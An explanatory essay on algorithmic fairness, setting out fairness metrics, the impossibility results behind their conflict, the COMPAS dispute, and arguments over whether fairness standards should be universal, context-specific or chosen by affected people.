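# Universal, context-specific and participatory standards for judging whether AI is fair

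## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

Banks, courts, employers and public agencies use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail and who gets a job interview. Most of these systems learn from records of past cases to predict, for example, whether a person will repay a loan or commit another crime. The field of algorithmic fairness studies whether such systems treat people justly. Evaluating a system's fairness requires comparing how it treats different people, usually members of different groups, and a standard for judging the comparison.

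Researchers have proposed dozens of standards for judging whether AI is fair, and the best-known ones are mostly incompatible. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces this conflict to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they could not all be met at once. Someone therefore has to choose which standard to use. Should the same standard apply to every system, or should each use have its own? And should experts and lawmakers make the choice, or the people who live with the decisions?

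### The choices inside an evaluation

A company that buys software to rank job applicants has to decide which groups to compare before it can judge whether the software is fair. It might compare women with men, applicants of different ethnic origin, or combinations such as older women with younger men. It also has to pick a fairness metric, a formula that compares how the software treats those groups. Finally, it needs a tolerance, the largest gap it will accept, because two groups almost never come out exactly equal. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Possibility of Fairness* that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be satisfactory, depending on the use.

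The company must also decide what counts as a correct prediction, a choice that is easy to overlook. Its records may show which past hires got good reviews from their managers, but not which hires did good work, let alone which rejected applicants would have done so.

Criminal courts face a sharper form of the same problem, because systems that predict reoffending learn from arrests. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. The data therefore record some people as law-abiding who offended but were never caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, every metric that relies on the record is distorted too. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of minor drug offenses, for which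 Black and white Americans who do the same thing face different rates of arrest and conviction. Practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead, which are probably less prone to this bias, and this helps somewhat but changes what the system predicts.

### Scope and authority

The scope of a standard is the range of systems to which it applies. A universal standard applies in the same form in every setting, while a context-specific standard applies to one use of a system in one place. Authority concerns who sets the standard and is separate from scope, so either experts or local people can set a universal standard or a context-specific one.

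Officials can set a single rule for many uses. A familiar example is the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. If an employer's selection rate for a protected group is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the gap counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule began in employment law. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that fairness researchers now use it as a general convention.

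Experts and officials can also set a different standard for each use of AI. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) propose that each task have its own measure of how similar two people are. They expect a regulator to impose this measure or a civil rights organization to propose it. A draft European technical standard would leave a comparable choice to the company that provides the system. According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, the provider would identify the groups at risk, justify a metric for each risk and set its tolerances before testing.

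People affected by a system, including those it makes decisions about, can help choose a fairness standard for a specific use. Bell and colleagues argue that practitioners need to talk with these people before selecting a metric. A city that builds a model to screen welfare applications, as Amsterdam did, could ask welfare recipients which errors they fear most and then test the model for those errors.

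The remaining combination is a universal criterion written by the public. Experts do not have to write a rule for it to apply to all uses. For example, a hypothetical national assembly of citizens, chosen by lot, could draft rules for every automated decision in the country. It might declare that no system may overlook qualified members of one group more than 1.25 times as often as qualified members of another.

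Arguments about whether fairness standards should be universal or context-specific therefore do not settle who should choose them. Evidence that hospitals and courts need different metrics supports context-specific standards, but it does not show that patients, rather than health ministries, should choose them.

### The metrics

Most fairness metrics start from the same small table, the confusion matrix, which sorts people by what the system predicted and what was true.

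| | System predicts yes | System predicts no |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer is yes** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **True answer is no** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

A "positive" is whatever the system looks for. That can be good news for the person, such as a prediction that an applicant is qualified, or bad news, such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. For a group of N people, the table yields these quantities:

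- Base rate, the share of the group that truly has the property: p = (TP + FN) / N
- Selection rate: (TP + FP) / N
- True positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN). The false negative rate, FNR, is 1 − TPR.
- False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision, or positive predictive value: PPV = TP / (TP + FP)
- False positive share: FP / N

The false positive rate and the false positive share have the same numerator but can differ widely. If a system wrongly flags 10 people in a group of 100, the false positive share is 10%. The false positive rate is also about 10% if the true answer is no for nearly everyone in the group, but it is 50% if the true answer is no for only 20 people.

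In the formulas below, Y is the truth about a person (1 for yes, 0 for no), Ŷ is the system's prediction, S is its score if it gives one, and G is the person's group, A or B.

*Demographic parity* holds if the system selects or flags each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The four-fifths rule is a loose version of demographic parity that sets a minimum ratio between groups' selection rates instead of requiring them to be equal. Demographic parity can be checked without data on true outcomes, which is an advantage where those data are unreliable. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to it. An employer could satisfy it by hiring qualified people from one group and picking at random from the other, as long as the percentages matched. And where base rates differ between groups, even a system that made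 no mistakes would violate it.

They propose *equalized odds* instead. Each group must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

A perfect predictor always passes this test. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the condition for y = 1. In lending, for example, people who will repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, but the chances for those who will default can differ.

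*Predictive parity* turns the comparison around. It starts from the people whom the system selected and looks at how many of them truly have the property:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

In other words, precision is equal, and a positive prediction is correct equally often in each group.

*Calibration within groups* applies the same idea to scores. Among people with a score of 0.7, 70% should turn out to be positives, in each group and for every possible score:

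P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity. If a court flags everyone who scores above 0.5, and those flagged mostly score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, precision will differ between the groups even though every score is accurate. Calibration also does not prevent deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighborhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. If majority and minority residents of each neighborhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

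All these metrics compare groups. *Individual fairness*, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, compares pairs of people. The system assigns each person x a set of probabilities M(x) over the possible outcomes, and for any two people

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

where d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand and D measures how different their chances are. If two loan applicants stand at a distance of 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Everything depends on d, and Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the availability of such a measure is among the hardest parts of their proposal.

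*Counterfactual fairness* compares each person with another version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a prediction as fair if it would have had the same probabilities had the person belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ(G←A) = y | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ(G←B) = y | X = x, G = A)

X stands for the person's other recorded traits, and Ŷ(G←B) is the prediction if the person belonged to group B and everything that group membership influences had changed accordingly. To calculate it, an analyst needs a causal model, a set of equations describing how traits influence one another. The analyst infers the person's unobserved background from the record, switches the group in the equations and works out the new prediction.

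Kusner and colleagues illustrate the point with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car color alone would overcharge members of that race, even though it doesn't use race to set prices.

Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) equates the two. Silva, who helped devise the original definition of counterfactual fairness, rejects that claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Silva argues that several causal models can fit the same data equally well, and that a system with equal selection rates may be counterfactually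 fair under one model and unfair under another. This answers the claim that the metrics are equivalent, but it also exposes a weakness of counterfactual fairness, since evaluators cannot tell from data alone which causal model to use.

### The COMPAS dispute

The modern argument over these definitions began with COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives US courts a score from 1 to 10 for a defendant's risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), by journalists at the news organization ProPublica, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what those defendants did over the following two years. It found that the tool was right about 61% of the time, with similar accuracy for white defendants (59%) and Black defendants (63%). But its mistakes differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants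 were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk, and among people who did, Black defendants were only about half as likely to have been labeled low-risk.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. Other critics of the ProPublica analysis showed that the scores were calibrated. ProPublica replied that the company's figures reflected the view of its customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to defendants, particularly those the tool had wrongly labeled future criminals.

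Both sides had their facts right. Chouldechova checked the tool on 6,150 of the Broward County defendants and found that it was approximately calibrated, had predictive parity at every cutoff from 4 upward, and had unequal error rates at every cutoff. She then showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool with predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates across those groups.

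### Why the metrics conflict

A small example shows the conflict. Napolitano imagines software that screens applications from two groups of 100 people, with 50 qualified people in group A and 20 in group B. Suppose that the software selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and that 80% of the people it selects in each group are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
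| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Selected | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected (TP) | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified but selected (FP) | 10 | 4 |
| Qualified but overlooked (FN) | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified and not selected (TN) | 40 | 76 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The software satisfies predictive parity and equal opportunity. It fails equalized odds, because an unqualified applicant in A is four times as likely to be selected as an unqualified applicant in B. It also fails demographic parity, because it selects 50% of applicants in A and 20% in B.

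Can a better design remove the gap in false positive rates and keep the rest? Some algebra gives the answer. In a group of N people with base rate p, the system correctly selects TP = TPR × p × N people. Precision is TP divided by everyone selected, so the number wrongly selected is FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV. Divide that by the number of people in the group whose true answer is no, (1 − p) × N, and the result is

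FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. The identity follows from the definitions alone, so it applies to a neural network, a points table and a human judge.

Chouldechova's result follows. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are equal, so any difference in p must produce a difference in FPR. The designer can shift the inequality to another metric but can't eliminate it. Each row of the next table starts from the same software and equalizes a different pair of quantities, with group A's figure first.

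| Quantities made equal | People selected | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and precision | 50 and 20 | 80% and 80% | 20% and 5% | 80% and 80% |
| FPR and precision | 12.5 and 20 | 20% and 80% | 5% and 5% | 80% and 80% |
| TPR and FPR | 50 and 32 | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 50% |
| Selection rate and precision | 20 and 20 | 32% and 80% | 8% and 5% | 80% and 80% |

To equalize false positive rates at the same precision, the employer could keep a random quarter of the people selected in A, but it would then find only 10 of that group's 50 qualified applicants. It could instead reach equalized odds by adjusting the finished system's decisions at random, as Hardt and colleagues show. It would keep 96% of its picks in B and add 16% of the people it had rejected there. On balance, this would not increase the number of qualified people selected in B, but it would raise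 the number of unqualified people selected from 4 to 16. The two groups' error rates would then be equal, but only half of the people selected in B would be qualified.

Yes-or-no decisions can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity, as the last row shows. Satisfying both in this case disadvantages qualified people in A, whose chance of selection drops to 32%, while qualified people in B still have an 80% chance.

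Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They want calibration within groups and two further conditions, which carry the idea of equal error rates over to scores: people who have the property should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who lack it. Let y be the average score of those who have it and x that of those who lack it. Calibration forces a group's overall average score to equal its base rate, because 70% of the people who score 0.7 are positives, and likewise at every other score. Therefore (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

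x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The factor p / (1 − p) also appears in the identity for yes-or-no decisions. With base rates of 50% and 20%, x has to equal both 1 − y and (1 − y) / 4. That is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a related reason. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups share the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With unequal base rates, this difference is zero only if the system selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless. Smola and Smola prove more generally that, when base rates differ, no useful score short of a perfect one can satisfy more than one of three families of metrics: equal score distributions, equal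 error rates and calibration.

When prediction is uncertain, a group with a higher base rate has more members who resemble positives on the available information, including many who will turn out to be negatives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At any shared cutoff, the score wrongly flags a larger share of negatives and misses a smaller share of positives in the 50% group than in the 30% group. Separate cutoffs can equalize the error rates, but then two people with the same risk may receive different decisions because they are in different groups.

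This accounts for much of what ProPublica found. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new offense on record within two years. At those rates, the identity implies that a tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups would still have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two, in part because COMPAS also identified a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants. To match the false positive rate and precision observed for white defendants, the tool would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

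Chouldechova's base rates are probably too high because she used ProPublica's data processing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its dataset, which had raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, however, and the conflict between the metrics remains as long as the two base rates differ at all.

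### What the theorems leave open

The theorems allow exceptions. If base rates are equal, all the conditions can hold together, for example if a system gives everyone the same score. They also hold if prediction is perfect. Chouldechova's result for yes-or-no decisions has a slightly wider exception. By the identity, when precision is 100%, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. An employer who selects only qualified people, and overlooks the same share of qualified people in each group, therefore satisfies both predictive parity and equalized odds.

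Changing the data to make base rates look equal is a poor way to reach the first exception. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites an experiment in which researchers did this by resampling hiring data. The usual metrics then suggested parity, but a check against data from an audit study still found a disparity of about 10%.

Actual base rates can also change. The theorems treat them as fixed, but people may adapt to the rule used to judge them. A person who expects an honest record to count, for example, has more reason to keep one. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that, when behavior responds to the rule, equal error rates and predictive parity can hold together even between groups that face different costs. The identity implies that, unless precision is perfect, the rule must then have made the groups' base rates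 equal. The proof establishes that such a rule can exist, but it doesn't show whether a court or lender could find one.

Fairness in practice also involves more than exact equality. The theorems allow a system to improve for both groups on every metric at once. Suppose better information about applicants raises the hiring software's true positive rate and precision from 80% to 90% in both groups. The false positive rates then fall from 20% and 5% to 10% and 2.5%, and the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to 7.5. An evaluator who checked only whether the rates were equal would miss this improvement.

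Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate versions of their three conditions require approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. These approximations can still leave considerable room. Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of error rates and precision that are arithmetically possible at different tolerances. With a tolerance of 5 points for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and precision, they found many combinations that satisfied all three where base rates differed by less than 20 points. They report that gaps of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

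In the hiring example, which has a gap of 30 points, whether a 5-point tolerance is enough depends on the true positive rates and precision. When both are around 80%, the false positive rates remain about 10 points apart even if the true positive rates and precision each differ by 5 points in the most helpful direction. When both are around 90%, the same allowance brings the false positive rates within 4 points of each other.

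Bell and colleagues also examined 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, the outcome of interest occurred among 39.9% of rural and 28.1% of urban students, and an acceptable selection existed at sizes from 5% to 90% of the students. For the German exam, with rates of 27.0% and 8.6%, none existed. The program that searched for selections had access to every student's outcome, so the mathematics result shows only that acceptable selections existed. A real system would have to find one using information available before the outcomes are known.

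Smola and Smola put a price on approximate fairness. For yes-or-no decisions, their bound is

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

The left side measures how well the system tells positives from negatives. In group B of the hiring example it is 75 points. With base rates 30 points apart, any system that tells them apart this well must have gaps in selection and error rates that add up to at least 22.5 points. The software in the example has gaps of 30 and 15 points, 45 in all, so the total could be reduced, but not to zero. According to the same paper, evaluators can't avoid choosing among metrics by testing for everything. As long as two groups' data differ, a system can pass any finite list of group metrics and still fail another, even with equal base rates.

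None of this determines which metric is right, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. The disagreement is largely about what a difference in base rates means. Corbett-Davies and Goel expect accurate predictions to produce unequal error rates when groups differ in risk. They argue that equalizing these rates often requires a court to treat some low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or some high-risk members of another as low-risk, which can hurt the people the metric is meant to protect. They would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race or sex where that improves the estimate, and apply one cutoff to everybody. In their example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk.

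Chouldechova considers a high-risk label that adds 12 months to a sentence. If the false positive rate is 20% in one group and 5% in another, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.8 months more in the first group than in the second. They serve the extra time because they belong to a group with a higher base rate of reoffending, which is not their fault. She suggests that it may be preferable, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity and set different cutoffs for the two groups. But the harm depends on how the scores are used. Some US courts use them to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, and there a high score may be a benefit.

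Kusner and colleagues question what a lender should predict. They argue that if employers' discrimination against a group makes its members more likely to default on loans, a lender should predict only the part of default risk that group membership does not cause. This target is defined so that base rates are equal across groups, which removes the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity. However, the lender has to trust a causal model to isolate that part, and it accepts some losses on loans it would have refused based on an ordinary forecast.

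In the hiring example, the choice of fairness metric depends partly on what the evaluator thinks the numbers 50 and 20 measure. An evaluator who believes they show who can do the job has reason to favor predictive parity and a single cutoff, but one who suspects they reflect which group got the training, or which group past managers liked, has reason to favor equal selection rates or to distrust the label altogether.

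## Arguments for universal criteria

There are several reasons to think that courts, employers and lenders should share at least part of a standard for fairness, even though each could decide for itself what a difference in base rates means and choose a metric accordingly.

### Hedden's coins and rooms

A universal criterion has to hold in every case, so a single counterexample is enough to refute it. The philosopher Brian Hedden uses this fact to eliminate most of the candidates. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven criteria that might be necessary conditions for fairness, including calibration within groups, predictive parity, demographic parity and both halves of equalized odds. His argument runs as follows:

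1. If fairness requires a criterion, every perfectly fair algorithm satisfies it.
2. A certain algorithm for predicting coin flips is perfectly fair.
3. That algorithm can violate ten of the eleven criteria at once.
4. Therefore, fairness does not require any of those ten.

In Hedden's case, each person is randomly given a weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and randomly assigned to room A or room B. The algorithm uses the labeled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

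Suppose that room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. Suppose also that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 20 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
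| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score, people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

In the incompatibility theorems, the conflict between metrics comes from unequal base rates, but in Hedden's coin example the metrics fail even though the base rates are equal. Most coins in room A are easy to predict, while those in room B have nearly even odds, so the algorithm makes more mistakes in room B. One might object that a guess about a coin can't be unfair to anyone. Hedden answers that even if the predictions carried prizes and penalties, nobody would be treated differently because of their room.

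The scores in this example are calibrated because each one is the person's true chance of getting heads. Of the 12 people who score 0.75, 9 get heads, and the other three scores are equally accurate. Moving people between rooms can change this only through luck in small samples. One example doesn't prove that fairness requires calibration, but Hedden gives a separate reason to think it may. Without calibration, the same score would be stronger evidence about members of one group than about members of another.

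The example also does not rule out a weaker criterion, Benjamin Eva's "base rate tracking". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes it as requiring each group's average score to mirror its base rate. The average score is 0.5 in both rooms, which matches the base rates. Calibration within groups guarantees this match, so no example in which calibration holds could rule out Eva's criterion.

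Hedden concedes that rooms are unlike races, since people haven't been oppressed for being in room A and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands. He replies that a necessary condition for fairness has to hold in artificial cases too. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that logic but argue that the coin example shows only that equalized odds is not necessary for every fair prediction, and that it could still be necessary for the kind that courts and banks make.

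Viganò and colleagues argue that a coin's chance of landing heads differs from a COMPAS prediction in where the probability comes from. Someone can find the coin's chance by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so COMPAS has to rely on what other defendants did. They compare two car insurers, one that sets a driver's premium from her own record and one that uses the records of people who resemble her. With the second insurer, she pays for accidents she didn't cause. They regard this as wrong unless something outweighs it, because it fails to treat her as an individual. They suggest that even if the benefits are large, such a prediction may be fair only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, which equalized odds might ensure.

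The legal scholar Frederick Schauer objects that judging people individually also relies on generalizations. Viganò and colleagues agree, but distinguish tossing one coin a thousand times from tossing a thousand coins once. They point out a difference between coins and defendants but don't show that equalized odds addresses it, and they say that experts don't yet know which metric would.

Hedden also gives a version of the example without coins. A score gives each real person's true probability of defaulting on a loan, and the people are then assigned to rooms at random. Error rates may differ between the rooms, yet nobody is disadvantaged by the room they are in. However, there is no guarantee that a model trained on other people's records will find each person's true probability.

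Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, raises this point against calibration itself. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score that means the same thing for two of them may not do so for others. Hu adapts an example of Eva's about drivers. Among drivers with a particular risk score, 3.75% of the young and 3.75% of the old are positives, so the score appears to mean the same thing for both age groups. But the figure is 5% for young drivers with bad credit, 2.5% for young drivers with good credit and 3.75% for old drivers with bad credit. The score's meaning for a young driver with bad credit therefore depends on whether one groups her with all young drivers or only with those who have bad credit.

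Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because an evaluator can always define a group that contains only the people the system got wrong. Hu concludes that the main reason for treating calibration as special fails, but not that calibration is worthless. Others doubt that fairness requires calibration at all. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating it is unfair in some cases and not in others. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that in ordinary hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

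In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) defends error rates with a different argument. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil suit. The juror's belief is the same in both cases, but a mistaken conviction is much worse than a mistaken order to pay damages.

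Hellman imagines a test that is right about 75% of the Greens and 76% of the Blues who test positive. If a parole board used a tool with the same figures, then among people who would not reoffend, it would wrongly label 59% of Greens and 8% of Blues as high-risk. She treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason to suspect unfairness. It isn't proof, because the ratio also depends on base rates.

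Hedden can accept much of this. He allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and he thinks a decision can be unfair even when the prediction behind it is fair. In that case a court might keep the scores and change the cutoffs. Hedden's argument leaves at most one of the eleven metrics, calibration, as a universal requirement, and the objections to calibration put even that in doubt. His argument doesn't rule out the other ten as the right standards for particular uses.

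### Equal moral status

A woman who applies for a job in the morning and a loan in the afternoon has the same moral standing both times. This suggests a more direct argument for a universal standard:

1. All people have equal moral status in every setting.
2. Treating someone as less than an equal is wrong because of that status, whatever the setting.
3. So if a kind of treatment wrongs people in this way in one setting, it wrongs them in all.
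4. Therefore, one standard of fairness should apply everywhere.

People who reject the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that different goods call for different rules of distribution can still object to the last step. A metric counts correct and incorrect predictions, but the same counts can describe very different treatment. For instance, a high-risk score can bring a longer sentence in one court and an offer of help in another. If people have equal status, careless imprisonment is wrong everywhere, but it doesn't follow that unequal false positive rates are wrong everywhere.

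A defender of a single metric could reply that the harm comes from how the prediction is used, not from the procedure that produced it. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion and separates procedural fairness from questions of distributive justice. This protects the universal criterion by limiting it to procedures. A court deciding whether to use a risk score for bail would still need another standard to judge how harms are distributed.

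The argument is stronger as a case for a universal principle. The philosopher Derek Leben offers a general theory of this kind in *AI Fairness* (2025). According to Miller's *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice*, the theory draws on John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Penguin Random House's *AI Fairness* explains that the theory covers employment, lending, education and criminal justice. But a company still has to choose which metric it considers correct, as Angus & Robertson's *AI Fairness* (2025) notes.

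The hiring software from the first section is one test of whether Rawls's question leads to the same metric in every setting. There, the question supports equal true positive rates, because qualified applicants who did not know their group would prefer a version that selects 80% of qualified people in both groups to one that selects 32% in group A and 80% in group B.

Suppose that a court uses the same software to decide whom to detain before trial. People who would not reoffend, and who did not know their group, would prefer false positive rates of 5% in both groups to rates of 20% and 5%. But the version with equal rates detains only 20% of the people in A who would reoffend, and someone who did not know her place in society might also turn out to be a victim. She would therefore consider different errors in detention than in hiring, and she could not choose a version for detention without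 weighing the harms.

*Fair equality of chances* puts a similar idea into a formula. People who are equal in whatever justifies an advantage should have the same expected advantage, regardless of group:

E(U | J = j, G = A) = E(U | J = j, G = B)

Here U is the advantage and J is what justifies differences in it. Under certain conditions, if J is the truth about a person and U is the decision, the formula becomes equalized odds. If J is the decision and U is the truth, it becomes predictive parity. Predictive parity could make sense if, for example, every patient who tests positive has a painful operation. These patients all bear the same burden, so members of each group should have the same chance of having needed the operation.

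But the choice of J can be controversial even within one clinic. In Hellman's example, about three quarters of those who test positive in each group are sick, so the operation would satisfy predictive parity. The test finds 91% of sick Greens but only 42% of sick Blues. A sick Blue could reasonably insist that illness is what justifies treatment, and by that standard the test is plainly unfair. Both sides could accept the same universal principle while disagreeing about J.

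Some principles of equality also have requirements that these metrics leave out. In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan consider a principle of equal opportunity that requires both judging applications by merit and giving people sufficient opportunity to become qualified. Even if the hiring software selected every qualified applicant and no one else, an evaluator would still not know whether group B had 20 qualified members instead of 50 because of worse schools.

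### Accountability

Northpointe defended COMPAS with a metric that COMPAS met. That doesn't show that the company chose the metric for this reason, but a provider free to choose could do exactly that. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that the many existing frameworks for governing AI say little about how to select between competing versions of fairness. The argument for fixing the metric is practical:

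1. Outsiders can compare two systems only if they measure the same quantity in both.
2. When base rates differ, an imperfect system must fail some metrics but can often pass others.
3. A provider that chooses its metric after testing can therefore often choose one that its system passes.
4. Therefore, someone other than the provider should fix the metric before the test.

Suppose four vendors sell the four versions of the hiring software from the first section. Each vendor tests its product on the same applicants, of whom 50 in A and 20 in B are qualified.

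| Vendor | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates | Predictive parity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| X | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Y | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Z | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Every vendor can truthfully advertise that it passes two fairness tests. A buyer who reads only Vendor X's brochure will not learn that it overlooks 80% of the qualified applicants in group A. If a regulator required equal true positive rates, W and Y would pass and the others would fail, whatever they chose to advertise.

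The regulator would have to specify more than the name of the metric. Z's false positive rates are 8% and 5%, a gap that looks small as a difference (3 percentage points) but large as a ratio (1.6). W wrongly selects 10 people in A and 4 in B, a gap of 15 percentage points in false positive rates but only 6 points in false positive shares.

A fixed metric can also be the wrong one. Corbett-Davies and Goel study a model of college admissions in which several popular definitions of fairness produce a class that is less diverse and less academically prepared than the college could otherwise admit. One definition would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications. A fixed tolerance has similar problems. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* argues that the four-fifths rule is a crude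 test that often flags the wrong practices and misses others.

Defenders of fixed criteria can give up on a universal metric and instead fix one for each use. An employer has to compare hiring tools with one another, not with a parole score. One metric per use is enough for accountability, as long as the provider can't choose it after seeing the results. However, a vendor might still describe its hiring tool as something else to fall under an easier standard.

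Publishing the results in full would help to close it. If every provider had to report the number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group, outsiders could calculate any of the metrics in the table. X's brochure would then matter much less. The rule could apply to every system that makes yes-or-no decisions, even without agreement on a universal metric. But people would still have to decide which gaps are acceptable, and the counts would be only as reliable as the records used to produce them.

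### A minimum that local preference may not override

A more modest proposal lets each place choose its own standard within limits. If a town voted to let its housing software reject applicants because of their race, the people who lost the vote would likely be the ones the software rejected.

1. Some ways of treating people are wrong even if most people in a place prefer them.
2. A standard that follows local preferences can permit such treatment.
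3. Therefore, some limits should bind every local standard.

The most familiar example of a universal criterion is a ban on using race or sex to predict outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the law prohibits this use in most contexts, and many people consider it wrong even where the trait has predictive value. Such a ban restricts the inputs to a decision but doesn't require any metric to be equal across groups.

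A ban on using race is also easy to get around. A lender's model that has no data on race can learn to rely on ZIP codes, which correlate with race because of housing segregation. Whether the ban should cover ZIP codes depends on what makes a trait a proxy for race. Under one definition, a trait is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with race. This excludes ZIP codes, because they also reflect income. Under another, a trait is a proxy if past discrimination explains the correlation, which probably includes ZIP codes. Two towns could therefore adopt the same ban and permit different models.

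A more serious objection is that the ban on using group membership can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Hellman suggests that unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants. A tool with access to race could use this trait only for white defendants, which would make it more accurate and fairer. In a simpler example from Hedden, the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. The only calibrated method is to score people by their room. A universal ban would then conflict with a universal demand for calibration, and Hedden is inclined to drop the ban.

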